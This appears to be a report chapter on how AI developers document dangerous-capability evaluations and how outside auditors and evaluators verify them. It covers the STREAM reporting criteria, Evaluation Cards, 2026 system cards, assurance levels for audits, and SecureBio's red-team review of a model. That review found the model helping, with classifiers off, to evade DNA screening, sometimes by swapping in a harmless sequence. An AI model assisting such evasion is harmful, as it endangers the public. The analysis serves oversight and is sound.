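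## What published records contain and how outsiders check them

The laws leave most details to developers, who therefore largely decide what the public can read about their models. To study those choices, one group of researchers read three model reports closely, and another used software to sort through about 100,000 test results.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, the standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Newer models have since replaced all three. The reports came out before STREAM, so their writers couldn't have followed it. They were among the most detailed reports of their time. Some other companies had published no report on their leading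 models, or too little to compare.

For most of the tests, two researchers separately judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle differences, and took a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. This procedure guards against one reader's mistakes, but it can't show whether STREAM's criteria are the right ones, since McCaslin was also the standard's lead author.

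| Model report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | The test it reported most fully | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The tests it reported most fully | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues also combined the best treatment of each criterion from the three reports into one hypothetical report. It would fully meet eight of the 23 criteria and partly meet another eight. Counting each partial success as half a point, it would score 12 out of 23.

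Each developer did something the others could copy. Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores on it. OpenAI also explained clearly how it changed the format of ProtocolQA. But none of the three reports met the other seven criteria for any test. They lacked, for example, a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

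Google's results were hard to interpret because its report gave no human scores. It compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but couldn't tell whether the model had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. They disclose that their comparison is flawed on the virology test, where the experts had to find every correct answer but the model had to pick only one.

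That difference in format also hid an improvement in OpenAI's models. On the easier version of the virology test, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that designed the test, later ran both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have concluded that the new model was no better at solving virology laboratory problems. OpenAI couldn't have used SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after the report, but it could have warned that scores on the easier version might have reached their ceiling.

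Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't show any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or producing a workable plan, a difference that matters a lot in judging the danger. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details blacked out and keeping the other 32 private so that no one can train a model on them.

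### Evaluation Cards

Three reports are too few to show how common such gaps are. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public tool the team built to gather test results from many sources, including leaderboards and developers' own reports. According to the abstract, the tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, though the introduction gives 101,955 results.

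The tool combines three kinds of data:

- descriptions of benchmarks, which a language model compiles from papers and online repositories
- records of test runs, from a shared database to which 30 organisations contributed
- facts about each model, such as its release date and size

Software then matches the different names for a model, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", so that its results appear under one entry. But the matching can hide a difference in system state, since "gpt-4-0613" is a dated version and "gpt-4" is not.

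Each score gets a path with up to five levels: the family of tests, the collection that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the part of it and the scoring rule. In one example, the score in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The invented shop could likewise give "Version A failed 1.5% of the time" the path "refund tests > hostile probes > all 40 stories > share of probes that led to a wrongful payment or promise." A manager could then see that the figure doesn't cover honest customers.

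Reuel and colleagues measure completeness as the share of fields in their form that a benchmark's documentation fills. They based the form on 52 papers, selected from 748 candidates, and refined the tool through interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Reproducibility depends on whether a result comes with the settings needed to repeat it, chiefly the randomness, the length limit, the prompt template and the use of reasoning. They found large gaps:

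- For the median benchmark, 10.7% of the fields were filled, equivalent to three out of 28.
- At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring path.
- Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings and developers 0.0%.
- Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
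- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

The 96.5% figure is strict because a result missing one setting counts the same as a result missing all of them. The 0.0% may also make developers look more secretive than they are. Outsiders often use standard testing software, and the shared database has programs that automatically import the settings from it. A developer's score may come from a blog post, where the settings appear in a footnote or not at all. An empty field therefore shows only that the tool has no value for that setting, and the developer may have published it elsewhere.

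The last two findings are less open to that objection, and they matter more for verification. Readers have a second measurement for very few scores, and where they do, it often disagrees with the first. This doesn't mean that half of the remaining scores would change too, since organisations probably choose to repeat the best-known tests. But disagreements are frequent enough that a buyer shouldn't rely on a small difference between two models when each developer tested its own.

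Evaluation Cards leave out much of the process before publication, including pilot runs and repairs made during testing, because developers seldom publish information about these steps in a form that software could collect. The cards therefore can't show whether a developer tested the same system before and after a repair.

### System cards in 2026

Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are far longer than the model cards of 2018, but their value as verification records depends mostly on whether they report the number and conditions of the probes, include results from before and after each change, and specify the remaining risks.

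Counts and conditions vary even within one card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives enough detail about its biology exercise, which involved five teams and 16 hours of work, for readers to see how small it was. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 is similarly precise about Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to the card's description, which Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly, so no model could have learned the answers from published papers.

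Readers can use those counts to work out how much the test could establish. If a model made one prediction for each experiment and got 15 of the 21 right, the Wilson interval for its underlying accuracy would run from about 50% to 86%, which barely excludes guessing. The experiments also come from only seven people, so results from the same laboratory may resemble each other, as the variants of the shop's stories do.

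The card gives readers less information about another test, EUREKA-Bench. The passage that Turner quotes lists five subjects, from enzymes to gene regulation, and explains that OpenAI grades a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, but it doesn't give the number of tasks. A third test, by the outside firm Sequitur Research, used a simulated laboratory and three harmless organisms. The conditions are clear, so readers can see that any conclusion about a real laboratory needs a further assumption.

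Both companies now publish dated change logs. Anthropic released its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and corrected it two days later. Figures in three sections were labeled Mythos when they should have been labeled Fable. Anthropic uses the two names for releases with different safeguards, so the labels identified the wrong system state. The company had also written that Fable 5 did best on one business simulation at "max effort", when the correct setting was "high effort". Anyone who tried to repeat the result from the first version would have used the wrong setting.

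OpenAI's changes were more substantial. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added another appendix, this one about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log.

These logs record changes to the document, to the tests and to products built after release, but not repairs made before release. An outside reviewer, SecureBio, gives a clear example of such a repair for GPT-6.2 Astra.

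For remaining risks, OpenAI relies heavily on ratings. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. It also rates Astra High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* for the earlier GPT-6 Astra defines the Critical rating as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. The rating describes what the model can do. To judge the risk that remains once the safeguards are on, readers also need to know which attacks the safeguards have resisted, how often they fail and what an attacker could do next.

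Anthropic's statement that it had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 is closer to a statement of remaining risk, because it concerns the safeguards and specifies a level of harm. The remaining risk also depends on who can use the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The risk from Mythos therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic checks applicants, which no test of the model can measure.

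In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the card's alignment risk section a "delta", meaning an account of what has changed since the previous assessment. This saves regular readers time, but anyone else has to find the earlier assessment and combine the two. A series of small changes can also add up to a large one that no single card describes.

The cards also include results from outsiders, though often briefly. In OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, the section on Apollo Research's alignment tests fits on page 43. The next chapter, on how well people can monitor the model, is 27 pages long, and the UK AI Security Institute's contribution takes up less than one of them. A summary that short may be accurate, but readers need the evaluator's own report to check it.

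### What an audit can conclude

A more detailed system card would still leave readers relying on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more can't fix this on its own, because some of the evidence is legitimately confidential and much of it requires expertise to interpret. They therefore propose independent audits.

How far others can rely on an audit depends on how deeply the auditors looked. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditors see and how much they must take on trust.

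| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What auditors can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors depend heavily on information that the company supplies | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
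| AAL-3 | Auditors take fewer assumptions for granted | Findings on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The deepest scrutiny | That the company hasn't deceived them in any way that materially matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer states that it ran a test only once. An auditor who sees only the files the developer hands over can check that the published score matches the log. An auditor who also has records of how the developer used its computers, and can interview the staff who ran the test, could look for runs missing from the log. To rule out a deliberate cover-up, the auditor would also need to know that those records were complete and that the developer had no other computers. Nobody can yet do this reliably at a large developer, so the highest level remains a research goal.

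Auditors' access can include a model's internals, its training, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportionate to the audit's scope and level of assurance. For example, an auditor checking only a refusal rate does not need board minutes.

They also want auditors to examine the company as well as its models. Their proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Testing one component can lead to what they call an abstraction error, which means mistaking a part for the whole. For example, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor exchanges without its bioweapon filters. Even a perfect test of the filters would not have revealed the problem, because they were switched off, but an audit of the company's practices might have.

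An audit's conclusions also go out of date, sometimes within days or weeks. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days after METR published its review of the risk report on the July models. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach conditions to each finding and withdraw it automatically when the conditions no longer hold. They also propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as management; a new review after each major release or serious incident; and automated checks of things that change quickly, such as a model's settings.

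### SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a summary of an outside review that led to a repair. SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's new model could help someone misuse biology and whether its safeguards would stop them. The dates were as follows:

- 26 October: SecureBio received access to the model.
- 30 October: it sent OpenAI its first findings.
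- 6 November: it received updated configurations that were candidates for launch.
- 13 November: it delivered its final report.
- 17 November: OpenAI released the model.
- 2 December: SecureBio published its summary.

OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the same model. Some had every safeguard that customers would encounter. In others, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, so that SecureBio could see whether the model itself refused. A "railfree" variant, which OpenAI never released, had neither the classifiers nor the model's own refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

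The main finding came from a test of whether an AI agent would help someone get round DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order use this screening to catch requests for dangerous sequences.

| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, all three configurations with production safeguards | 100% |
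| GPT-6.2 Astra, railfree | 0% |

With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had still refused every request in this test, but the new model refused almost none. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed this change, because the classifiers blocked everything. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important second layer of protection because attackers may get past the classifiers and OpenAI may switch them off for trusted customers.

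The 2.1% needs interpretation because in some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This was less risky than following the request exactly, but its advice might still work with a dangerous sequence. A grader that sorted replies only into refusals and non-refusals would have missed this behaviour.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version, and the refusal rate rose to 100%. A verification record should include before-and-after results like this one, which gives both figures for the same test with the same classifiers switched off. But like a rerun of the invented shop's 30 successful frauds, the result doesn't show that the repair works beyond the test that exposed the fault.

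SecureBio also tested the model's knowledge of virology. With the classifiers off, the model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The 61% is "refusal-corrected", meaning that it excludes questions the model refused. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, its refusal-corrected score is 60%, but a user who asked all 100 questions would get only 36 right answers. The corrected score is therefore better for judging a model's ability than for estimating what a user would get.

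The exchange over refusals led to a fix, but METR's outside review left a disagreement unresolved over Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had quoted only METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low, the quotation would have been accurate but would have misled readers by leaving out that disagreement.

### Payment, time, expertise and secrecy

Auditors commonly depend on the companies they examine for money, access or both, which gives them a reason to be lenient. A company can also consult several auditors privately and publish only the most favourable report. If each auditor independently had a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw, a company that consulted four would have a 76% chance of getting at least one report that missed it.

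As remedies, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between audit work and the AI industry, in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor. A new non-profit body would supervise auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises financial auditors in the United States. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

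Some of the paper's contributors would benefit if audits became common. Brundage works at AVERI, one of the evaluators in Google's double-blind trial. Others work at the model evaluators METR and Apollo Research, the testing and certification company UL Solutions, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Their argument for more audits deserves the same caution as a developer's argument for fewer. But several of their remedies would restrict auditors, which is harder to explain by self-interest.

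METR's unpaid agreement with Anthropic avoids the problem of fees, but an unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer to invite it back. The agreement also let Anthropic review and edit the published summary. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies should have a chance to correct factual errors, provided that they can't influence the conclusions. A simple safeguard would be to publish the company's requested changes next to the final text, so that readers could see whether those changes corrected errors or softened findings.

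Outside reviewers also have little time. SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report, including only seven with the launch candidates. OpenAI then had four days with the final report before the release. The first findings took only four days and led to a repair, so a short review can still be useful, though it is better at finding faults than at showing that there are none.

Developers want time to fix problems before outside assessors publish, and OpenAI has asked assessors for this. SecureBio's summary appeared 15 days after the release, by which time the weakness had been fixed. Fixing the weakness first protected the public, and readers can work out the sequence from the dates in the summary.

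The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve quickly. A thorough audit of a leading developer needs experts in AI testing, security and management, and in fields related to particular dangers, such as virology. SecureBio has virologists who questioned GPT-6.2 Astra by hand, but its review doesn't cover the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract what they can't do themselves, and they propose accreditation with separate endorsements for each specialty. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, which would leave careless auditors liable.

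They warn that rapid growth could turn audits into a box-ticking exercise. The six companies that signed the White House Accord may test this warning, because all must hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. If they hire faster than qualified people become available, some of the audits will be weak, and readers will have little basis for judging them unless the auditors publish details of their access, hours and expertise.

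Developers limit access mainly to protect confidential information, a reason the other parties largely accept. A model's parameters are worth stealing, and a full account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise material that nobody outside the company may see. Someone would have to check these summaries, because leaving out even one important email could mislead the auditors.

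Reed and colleagues, two of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want more of the evidence to be public. Several developers already share details privately with government institutes, but the institutes may have little time to review them before a release, and a wider group of experts could notice mistakes that a small one missed. The two proposals suit different evidence. A developer can publish the number of questions, the settings and the human scores without helping an attacker, which leaves the auditors' limited time for evidence that must stay secret.
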